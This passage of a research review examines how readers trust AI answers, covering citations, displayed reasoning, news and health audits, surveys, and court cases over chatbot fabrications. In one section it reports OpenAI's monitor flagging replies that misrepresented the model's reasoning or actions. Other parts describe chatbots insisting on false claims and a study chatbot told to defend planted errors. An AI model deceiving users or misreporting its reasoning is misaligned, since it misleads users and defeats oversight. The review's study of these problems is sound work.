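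The 0.27-point gap is also hard to interpret. Participants moved the mouse over a citation for only 9.8% of the answers that had one, and for the rest they couldn't tell random citations from valid ones. If the gap came only from those checks, each one would have had to lower trust by nearly three points on average. Yet participants still gave an average trust rating of 7.55 to answers whose random citations they had checked. Chance differences between the groups, or between the questions they asked, probably explain much of the gap. It is safer to conclude that a bracketed citation number slightly raises trust among readers who mostly don't check the source.

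In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment in which 4,927 US adults rated Google's AI answers to nine search queries on subjects such as inflation, vaccines and gun control. Adding reference links significantly raised trust and willingness to share the answer. Trust was no lower when the references included a broken, invalid or invented link.

However, this was a fairly weak test because the researchers replaced only one of the references. They made no replacement for two of the nine queries, where Google's own references already included hallucinated ones. The increase in trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine queries. People who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw none, so the links encouraged some examination as well as trust.

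In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), visitors to a website typed in any question they liked, saw answers from two unnamed AI search systems side by side and could vote for the one they preferred. The researchers collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks. People tended to prefer answers with more citations.

For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. They then estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning a vote. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with winning.

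Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with many citations, some irrelevant, may also be more thorough. People can prefer an answer without believing it, and fewer than a fifth of the questions were simple factual ones.

### Why the findings differ

| Study | Sources | Checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Real and relevant | Opened in 26% of cases | Fewer wrong answers accepted |
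| Ding and colleagues | Valid or random | Mouse over a citation for 9.8% of answers | Higher trust with citations |
| Li and Aral | Valid, or with one replaced | More clicks than without references | Higher trust, whether or not all were valid |
| Miroyan and colleagues | Supporting, irrelevant or contradicting | Not part of the analysis | Supporting and irrelevant citations both linked to preference |

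These results are compatible. A false link can have the same effect as a real one on readers who don't open it, but some readers who open a link to an accurate, relevant page will discover the error in the answer. Only the first study measured whether people accepted answers the researchers knew to be wrong; the others measured trust or preference. Participants in the first study became more confident while accepting fewer wrong answers, so trust can rise without overreliance rising.

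None of the four studies measured how many people accept wrong answers that come with false or irrelevant links. Kim and colleagues suspect that such links would not help and might do harm. This gap matters because models that have to supply references from memory often invent some.

The headphones customer's link is real, but it most resembles the irrelevant citations in the *Search Arena* study. She therefore probably won't get the benefit that real sources had in the first study, even if she opens the link.

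### Displayed reasoning steps

Some assistants show the steps a model wrote before its answer, or a summary of them. Readers may take these as a record of how the model reached its answer, but the steps don't necessarily reflect what it computed.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether such displays help people who can't check an answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from India's competitive engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, and half were wrong. Participants earned a small bonus for correct judgements.

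| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning steps | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the steps | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

(The figures for wrong answers follow from the other two columns.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning steps and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their results support this more clearly for one-sided arguments than for reasoning steps, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only two. They also say that the steps increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their data, false trust was highest, at 47%, when people saw only the answer, and was between 41%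 and 44% in the other groups.

Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few points could be chance. The most promising result, that people accepted wrong answers less often when they saw arguments on both sides, could also be chance. The summaries, which are closest to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users, made little difference.

Arguments on both sides might still work better than a link for the headphones question, because the argument against 14 days would include the gap in the policy if the model detected it.

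Li and Aral showed some participants a general explanation of how Google's AI search works, based on Google's own, that listed the system's strengths and weaknesses. The explanation had no effect on trust on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. A company that publishes such a page to make new users careful might therefore increase their trust instead.

### Length, branding and placement

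Longer answers also tend to win votes. In the *Search Arena* data, the coefficient for length was 0.33, slightly higher than for either kind of citation, but it fell to 0.16 for simple factual questions. Length may matter less to a customer who only wants to know a return period.

These votes can't separate the effect of length from that of content, because longer answers usually contain more information. The experiment with Theta has the same limitation, since its explanations added both words and details. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people found explanations convincing even when they had little content, which suggests that padding alone might make an answer more convincing. To test this on AI answers, researchers would have to lengthen a wrong answer without adding information, and none of the experiments described here did so.

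Apparent approval from other users can also affect trust. Li and Aral added a line to some answers saying what percentage of users had found the information helpful. The percentages were random, but people trusted answers with low percentages significantly less than answers with high ones. A shop that displays such ratings could therefore make customers more likely to trust an invented rule if earlier customers liked the answer and never found out that it was wrong.

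There is much less evidence on an organisation's name and logo. Blanchard and colleagues say that a branded interface may make it harder for users to judge how far to trust an answer, but call the subject understudied. None of the 18 studies in their table varied the branding. A direct test would show people the same invented return period under a shop's logo, an unknown company's logo or no logo, and record how many acted on it. People might sensibly trust the shop's version most because the shop can make the rule true by honouring it, not because they misjudge the software.

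These studies also didn't test placing AI answers above search results. Li and Aral came closest by showing people the same text either as an AI answer or as a Google-style featured snippet, a box that quotes a web page. They told participants which answers came from AI. People trusted the AI version less, although this was the only result whose significance level changed in a further statistical check. The two versions differed in both label and layout, and each answer appeared on its own page, so the comparison doesn't show whether people trust an answer more when it appears above a list of links.

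## Observations of real use: conversations, audits and surveys

In most of the experiments on readers, researchers chose the AI's answers in advance and showed each one as a finished reply. People using a real assistant write their own questions, leave things out, ask follow-up questions and often get several suggestions at once. Studies of real systems and ordinary tasks can show how often problems arise in real use. But the researchers seldom control the prompt or the interface, so they usually can't tell which of the two caused an error.

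The first two studies are also experiments, since the researchers set the tasks and, in one study, planted the errors. They belong here because participants could converse with the model as they liked.

### Conversations about symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three randomly assigned groups each used a different model. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

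| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People with a model did worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, though the paper's abstract says they did "no better than the control group". The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing a course of action, which participants got right 43% of the time overall.

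On average, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points from the models' solo test to the conversations, and by at least another 34 from the conversations to the final answers. The first drop came partly from participants leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later.

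Similarly, if a customer of the headphones shop asks how long she has to return headphones but doesn't mention that she has opened them, the assistant will probably answer "30 days". The policy supports that answer, but the answer doesn't apply to her. Better documents wouldn't fix this, because the missing fact is about the customer. The assistant would have to ask her whether she has opened the headphones.

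*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this problem the "preformulation gap" and points out that doctors close it by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper therefore tests, among other things, whether a model asks the key questions before it gives advice.

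The second drop happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were on the list. Participants were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

This looks different from the experiments in which people accepted 70% or 80% of an AI's answers, but the tasks differed too. Readers who see one answer can accept or reject it, while readers who see several must choose among them. The low scores don't mean that participants distrusted the models. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but a confident tone doesn't help people choose if the model sounds equally confident about every suggestion.

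Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that a slightly different message would produce the opposite advice.

Bean and colleagues repeated the test with a model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their scores also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A shop that tests its assistant only on simulated customers could therefore badly overestimate how well it will work with real ones.

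The participants weren't ill, and all three models date from 2024. Newer models would probably score higher when tested alone, but better medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily fix the loss that happened after the model had made a correct suggestion, which was much of the total.

### Behaviour that accompanies overreliance

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 participants recruited from two universities used a chatbot to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. (These are not the Liu and colleagues who studied how models express uncertainty.) A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include plausible errors, such as false admission prices,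 and to defend them if challenged.

Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers compared the groups with how far the planted errors had affected each participant's work. They found five patterns:

- **Copying:** in the trip task, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
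- **Reading the task:** people who began by reading the instructions or the article, before turning to the chatbot, tended to rely on it less.
- **Returning to the chatbot:** in the ranking task, some people with high overreliance went back to its answer for each item. Those with low overreliance read it once and then ranked the items themselves.
- **Editing:** people with low overreliance corrected particular words, while others moved large blocks of text.
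- **Hesitating:** nine people paused and then questioned the chatbot, but ended up adopting its errors.

The last pattern matters most for verification. One participant told the chatbot why they disagreed and reported that "it convinced me". Another asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" These people were skeptical and made an effort, but they took their doubts back to the source of the error instead of checking the answer elsewhere. The headphones customer would make the same mistake if she asked the assistant whether it was sure about the 14 days.

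However, a real model might have corrected its errors when questioned, so the instruction to defend every error may have made questioning the chatbot look less useful than it is. The scoring method also partly explains the link between copying and overreliance. Liu and colleagues counted the planted errors left in the finished trip plan, so people who pasted more of the chatbot's text would tend to keep more errors, however carefully they had read it.

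The participants had 15 minutes for each task, and the researchers made the tasks hard to finish in that time without the chatbot, so some of the copying may reflect haste. Liu and colleagues suggest that software could use these patterns to decide when to prompt a user to check, but say they have too little data to build a reliable predictor.

### Deception in real traffic

Companies that run assistants can examine far more conversations than any laboratory can. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI ran an automated monitor over a large set of conversations representative of its real traffic. The monitor used the models' hidden reasoning to detect replies that misrepresented that reasoning or the actions the model had taken. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from the reasoning version of GPT-5.

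In a test on conversations that OpenAI had already classified, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct (its precision), and it caught 84% of the deceptive replies (its recall). If both rates hold for real traffic, the share of deceptive replies is

flagged share × precision ÷ recall

which gives 2.1% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84, or about 2.0%, for GPT-5 and 4.6% for o3. Precision depends on how common deception is, though. If it was rarer in real traffic than in the test set, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms, and the true rates would be lower.

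These rates are well below the 9% and 87% that OpenAI found when it removed charts from questions, as expected, since most real prompts don't lack an essential source. They also measure deception rather than fabrication. A model that invents a 14-day return period with no sign of doubt in its reasoning may not count as deceptive, because its reply matches its reasoning, and some of the flagged replies didn't involve invented facts.

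GPT-5 did worse than o3 in only one category of deception, where the system prompt required the model to cite sources and it left them out. OpenAI says there was often no relevant source to cite. When there is none, leaving out the citation breaks the instruction but is better than inventing a reference. But unless the prompt also tells the model what to write in that case, readers can't tell whether there was no source or the model left one out.

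OpenAI also measured factual errors on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing turned on. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave 78% fewer responses with at least one major error than o3 did. A model with web access graded the responses and agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch errors the human checkers had missed.

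Traffic averages can also hide failures that few users run into, such as GPT-5.2's poor results with missing images. Outside researchers can't easily check any of these figures, because they don't have access to the conversations or the hidden reasoning.

### Audits of answers about news

Outsiders can audit an assistant by asking it questions and grading its answers. The largest such audit on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries put 30 real audience questions to the free versions of four assistants and graded 2,709 answers.

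| Assistant | At least one significant problem | Significant problem with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate of sourcing problems, which would be about 18% without it. The category covers claims that the cited page doesn't support, false statements about where information came from, and answers with no sources, so it is broader than fabrication. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers.

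In one example, when asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini repeated claims from a satirical Radio France segment as fact. It attributed its answer to the Radio France segment but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. A reader who trusted Radio France would have had good reason to believe the answer, and the wrong link would have made it harder to find out that the segment was satire.

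The prompts may have contributed to such errors. Each question opened with an instruction to use the participating organisation's own sources where possible. If the organisation had published little on the subject, the assistant might have claimed more than that material supported or attributed other material to the organisation, much as models invent references when asked for them. "Where possible" allowed the assistant to use other sources, but the audit didn't include the same questions without the instruction, so nobody can say how much difference it made. The graders also knew they were judging AI, and worked for organisations that compete with it for readers.

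The assistants declined to answer 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC audit. The BBC and EBU take this as a sign that assistants have become more willing to answer, whether or not they can answer well. That may be right, but they also say the two audits aren't directly comparable, because the first involved only the BBC. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two audits.

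A low refusal rate isn't necessarily a fault. Most of the questions had answers in published reports, and the companion BBC/EBU toolkit lists refusing legitimate news questions as an error. Testing whether the assistants abstain when they should would require questions that no available source answers. This audit came closest with questions about fast-moving news. 47% of the answers on the death toll from an earthquake in Myanmar had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

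When it released the audit, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still campaigning with the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). A Polish readership research organisation has also run a study using the audit's design. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that its results, presented in January 2026, were similar to those from other countries.

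A smaller test gives a closer look at links. As Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* recounts, the journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy asked seven chatbots every day for a month for the five most important news events in Quebec, with the address of a specific article for each. He collected 839 addresses:

| What the address led to | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An actual article | 311 | 37% |
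| Nothing specific, because the address was incomplete | 239 | 28% |
| Nothing, because the address didn't work | 140 | 17% |
| An invented source or a site that wasn't a news outlet | 149 | 18% |

Only 142 of the 311 articles matched the chatbot's summary, so about one in six of all the addresses it gave led to an article that fully supported what it had written. Roy used a single prompt about one province, which demanded five stories and a source for each, regardless of what the chatbot had found. The results may therefore reflect demands for sources more than everyday questions. They still suggest that many users get worse links than the real, relevant ones tested in the experiments.

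A link can also work and support the claim but lead to an unreliable source. In September 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* reported on an audit by Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation. An assistant that accurately repeats propaganda, like one that repeats an outdated shop policy, hasn't fabricated anything, and checking its answer against the link would reveal no error.

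### Health answers and their disclaimers

Audits of health answers are harder to sum up in a single rate, because a harmless omission and a dangerous instruction can both count as errors. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites two recent examples. Draelos and colleagues (2026) put patients' questions to public chatbots, looking for failures, and found some problematic or unsafe responses. Kopka and colleagues (2025) found that symptom checkers, language models and laypeople were only moderately accurate at judging how urgently someone needed care, and that their accuracy varied widely.

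Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured a decline in the medical disclaimers that models include in their answers, so readers may see fewer reminders to be careful. These disclaimers are part of the reply, unlike the fixed notice at the bottom of a chat window, so they can disappear when a developer updates the model even if the interface stays the same.

It is unclear how much protection readers have lost as disclaimers have become less common. The randomised tests of warnings found only small or uncertain benefits, and a disclaimer on every medical answer wouldn't have helped Bean and colleagues' participants choose among several suggested conditions. But a model that stops adding "see a doctor" to answers about a common cold may also stop adding it where it matters, and a fall in the average rate of disclaimers doesn't show whether this has happened.

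### What users say and what they do

In BBC research published alongside the news audit, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35. In the Reuters Institute's annual survey, the share of people who use chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. For health questions, most respondents in a US survey, *Laypeople’s Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, still turned to search engines first and considered them more useful.

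*New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), an article in the trade publication Press Gazette, reports survey evidence that trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. If so, a false attribution, like the one to Radio France, would be more persuasive than a missing one. Errors can also harm the news organisation. In the BBC research, 42% of adults said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

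Yet only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). A news brand's name could therefore raise trust in an answer among many people who never open the article.

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they recognise hallucinations. Of the 96 usable comments, 46% described some form of checking. The rest described judging the answer by how it looked, for instance whether it was illogical, too general or lacked sources. A plausible invention such as the 14-day rule would pass most of those tests, as would an invented citation that nobody looked up.

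About 30% of the comments on checking described going back to the same model to repeat the question, ask for a source or ask how confident it was. Only around a third of all the usable comments therefore mentioned another source, such as a textbook or the result of running the code. Repeating the question exposes some guesses, because the answer may change. It won't expose the errors that Kim, Gal and colleagues found, which recur when the question is reworded. Asking the model for a source can produce another fabrication.

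Some students also thought of the model as a search engine that makes something up when its database has no answer. This is technically wrong, but it could make them rightly suspicious of answers about obscure facts. It could also make them too trusting when a model repeats a common misconception.

The students could describe only the hallucinations they had noticed, and complaints have the same limitation. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite an analysis of three million app reviews in which hallucinations made up 1.75% of reported AI errors. A customer who believed an invented rule and never found out would have had nothing to report, so a company that relies on complaints will undercount the most convincing fabrications.

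Stated checking is also hard to compare with observed checking, because researchers count different things.

| What the researchers counted | Stated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users who click through to links (Reeves) | 25% of users | – |
| Comments on detection that mention checking (Shoufan and Esmaeil) | 46% of comments | – |
| Use of linked sources for medical questions (Kim, Liao and colleagues) | 64–72% of answers | 31–35% of answers |
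| Links opened for factual questions (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues) | – | 26% of cases |
| Mouse moved over a citation (Ding and colleagues) | – | 9.8% of answers with citations |

Only the medical experiment measured both reported use of sources and actual clicks for the same people, who reported using the sources about twice as often as they clicked on them. The one in four in the first row is a share of people, so it isn't comparable with the 26% further down, which is a share of answers. Someone who opens one link a month can truthfully say she clicks through while leaving nearly every answer unchecked.

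The observed rates don't reflect everyday use either, because all three come from people who knew they were in a study. A shop could get a better figure from its own records by counting how many customers who asked about opened goods went on to open the policy or phone the help desk. If it also randomly assigned customers to one of two versions of the chat window, it would have the control that surveys and audits lack, and the customers would be making decisions about real purchases.

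## Legal cases in which an AI answer was taken as binding

If the headphones shop refuses to honour the 14-day rule that its assistant invented, the customer can accept the loss or make a legal claim. With $60 at stake, most people will accept the loss. The few disputes that reach a court leave a detailed record of what the assistant wrote, what the person did next and who paid.

### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

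The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had "already travelled" could still get the lower rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

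The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, which stated that the policy did not apply to requests made after travel. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day, and an employee said the fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned applying afterwards, and Moffatt did not discover the error from the call.

Moffatt bought two tickets at the ordinary price, about $1,640 in total, and applied for the discount within a week. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. The two sides couldn't agree, and Moffatt claimed $880.

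Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, and the tribunal found all five elements of the claim: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and this caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues describe this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate entity, but that was the tribunal's interpretation. The tribunal called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of a website that the airline was responsible for.

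The link didn't help Air Canada either, because the airline didn't explain why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff but didn't supply the relevant part, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether those terms could have protected it.

The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. (Two slips in its addition seem to have cost Moffatt $20. The fares and taxes it lists give damages of $670.88.)

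### Why the chatbot's answer was not a contract term

In the Air Canada chatbot case, the tribunal held that the airline had carelessly given false information and had to compensate a person who relied on it. It didn't hold that the chatbot had changed the airline's policy or added a term to the contract. GZERO Media's report that Air Canada had to "honor the promises" its chatbot made is therefore imprecise, but understandable, because the tribunal valued the flights at the bereavement fare, so the award roughly equalled the promised discount.

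The headphones example shows the difference. Suppose that the $60 headphones are worth $35 to the customer once opened. If the 14-day rule were a term of her contract, she could return them within that period and get her money back. If the shop is liable only for negligent misrepresentation, the aim is to put her in the position she would have been in without the false statement. In simplified form:

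| What the customer would have done without the false answer | Under a contract term | For negligent misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Returned the headphones unopened for a refund | $60 back when she returns them | $25, the lost refund minus the value of the opened headphones |
| Opened and kept them | $60 back when she returns them | Nothing, because the answer caused no loss |

Someone who already knew the real policy couldn't show that they relied on the chatbot's answer, so they would have no claim for misrepresentation. A passenger who reads about Moffatt's case today therefore can't use that answer to get a discount.

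Companies can also settle such matters without a court. In April 2025, the support bot of Cursor, a programming tool, told a user that a subscription covered only one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that the bot had invented the policy and that Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell publicly corrected it. The bot went by the name Sam, so a customer could easily have thought an employee was stating the company's rules. The invented rule was stricter than the real one. A customer who believed it might have cancelled, and a refund or correction would reach only those who complained or happened to see the correction.

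### A chatbot that promised compensation

A Chinese court considered whether an AI's promise binds the company that runs it. The Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026) gives the fullest account. In June 2025, a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university and received inaccurate information about one of the university's campuses. When he objected, the chatbot replied that the campus did exist and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He then showed it admissions information from the university's website, and its next reply acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court.

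He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The court held that an AI has no legal personality and so can't make a declaration of intent, the act by which a person takes on an obligation. The court also held that an AI can't act as the company's messenger, agent or representative, so the promise wasn't the company's either.

That left the claim that the false information had harmed the user. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service, not a product, and so don't apply strict product liability. A provider is liable for an error only if it was at fault. The developer argued that it had taken sufficient care and that the user had lost nothing. The court rejected the user's claim, and according to Sixth Tone, neither side appealed.

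Neither this ruling nor the Air Canada decision treated a chatbot's words as a promise that bound the company, although the two seem to conflict. Moffatt won because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care and Moffatt had lost money as a result. Air Canada's chatbot was also there to explain the airline's own rules, while the Chinese one was answering a question about a university its operator didn't run. It is unclear whether the Hangzhou court would reason the same way about a shop's chatbot that misstates the shop's own terms.

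### False statements in Google's AI Overviews

An AI answer can also harm someone who never asked the question. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled in a case about two related publishing companies that appeared in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. The search combined the name of the publisher's online shop with "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested.

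The overviews began with "Ja" ("yes") and then described dubious practices, including subscription traps. They linked the publishers to other companies, but the court found that none of the cited pages made that connection. The first source was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

German law distinguishes between direct and indirect responsibility, as Vetrugno (2026) explains on an Oxford University law blog. Courts have long treated conventional search engines as indirectly responsible for what they display, so a search engine generally has to act only after someone tells it of an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly responsible because the overview was Google's own statement. The overview summarised and evaluated the search results in its own words, gave advice, and made claims that appeared in none of the results. Google had also chosen to offer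 the feature and controlled how it worked.

The court did not decide whether Google should have to check an overview only after receiving a complaint, because the publishers had already complained in February. It issued an interim injunction against most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal, according to ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses*.

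Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court ruled differently in a trademark case about AI Overviews that recommended cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, reports that the Berlin court saw these overviews as a search format and not as Google's own commercial communication. The overviews largely matched the ordinary search results, and each statement linked to a result that supported it.

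The two courts applied different areas of law, so the contrast between their rulings doesn't clearly show what makes an answer the provider's own. But the rulings suggest that a company faces more legal risk from an answer that goes beyond its sources. If so, fabrication increases that risk because a fabricated statement is more likely to be false and a court is more likely to attribute it to the company.

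### What disclaimers are worth in court

A warning can affect a legal claim by showing that the company took care, or by making it less reasonable for the reader to rely on the answer. Both points matter in a claim like Moffatt's, but they don't help the company much if the law doesn't require fault and the injured person isn't the reader, as in the Munich case.

Google argued there that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that a speaker is still liable for a false statement that readers could disprove. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. The overview made sense on its own and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to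 open every link.

Under this reasoning, a clear warning inside the answer might matter, since the court noted that there was none. But the court's main point, that the chance to check doesn't excuse a false statement, would apply even with a warning.

The Hangzhou court gave warnings more weight. It considered the developer's reminders to users when deciding whether the company had met its duty of care, according to CTILS's case note *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*. Liang advises providers to keep records of the warnings they display, and says that filters, retrieval, and conspicuous, repeated warnings have helped companies defend against claims.

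Warnings had small or uncertain effects in experiments, so a notice could help a company in court even if it hardly changes what readers do. If courts asked for evidence that a warning worked, companies would have a reason to test theirs.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that disclosure gives an organisation only limited legal protection, and cite the Air Canada decision. That decision supports their conclusion indirectly at best. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's defence that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy, but the decision mentions no warning on the chatbot, so it doesn't establish how much protection a warning would have given.

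Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. The article doesn't require a warning about mistakes, a confidence score or a link to a source. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026.

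A support bot with a human name would need to make clear that it is an AI, but the headphones shop's assistant could comply fully and still invent a return period. Compliance also isn't a defence to other claims. The LG München I noted that the Act's complaints procedure adds to existing legal remedies rather than replacing them. The court issued the injunction even though Google had labelled its overview as AI-generated.

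### Invented citations in court filings

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury claim brought in New York against an airline, was the first case of invented citations to become widely known. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their legal research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that didn't exist.

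When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the lawyers who had cited the cases submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. According to the court's opinion, one of these lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether an invented case was real, and ChatGPT had answered that it was. The judge fined these lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the false cases instead of correcting the record.

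A more recent New York case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, had much worse consequences. According to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), the defendant's lawyer filed a brief in June 2025 in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. When the judge ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, as did another brief he filed while the matter was still open.

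He told the court under oath that he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself.

In February 2026, the judge found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. She wrote that she didn't oppose using AI for legal research. Even by his own account, the lawyer had broken the federal rule on court filings by citing cases he hadn't read. In October, she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs personally.

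Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court cases involving hallucinated material. It contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 23 November, it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The decisions come from dozens of countries, and many involve people without a lawyer. In general, the database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the total leaves out false citations that nobody noticed.

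The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, but more careful lawyers could also explain it. The latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions. In the *Flycatcher* case, almost eight months passed between the first false brief and the ruling on sanctions.

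Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". The count alone can't show whether he is right, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. A thousand cases would be 1% of 100,000 such filings but 0.01% of 10 million. US court records are also easier to search than those of other countries, so the database covers the United States better and can't be used to compare how careful lawyers are in different places.

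The output of specialised research tools still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that use retrieval. It also reports that, in May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules to require filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist. Such a rule makes the person who files the document responsible for checking, regardless of the software's interface.

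### Prompts and screens in the legal record

Judges' decisions contain much less about prompts than an experiment would, because judges need to know whether a statement was false and who was responsible for it, but seldom why the software produced it.

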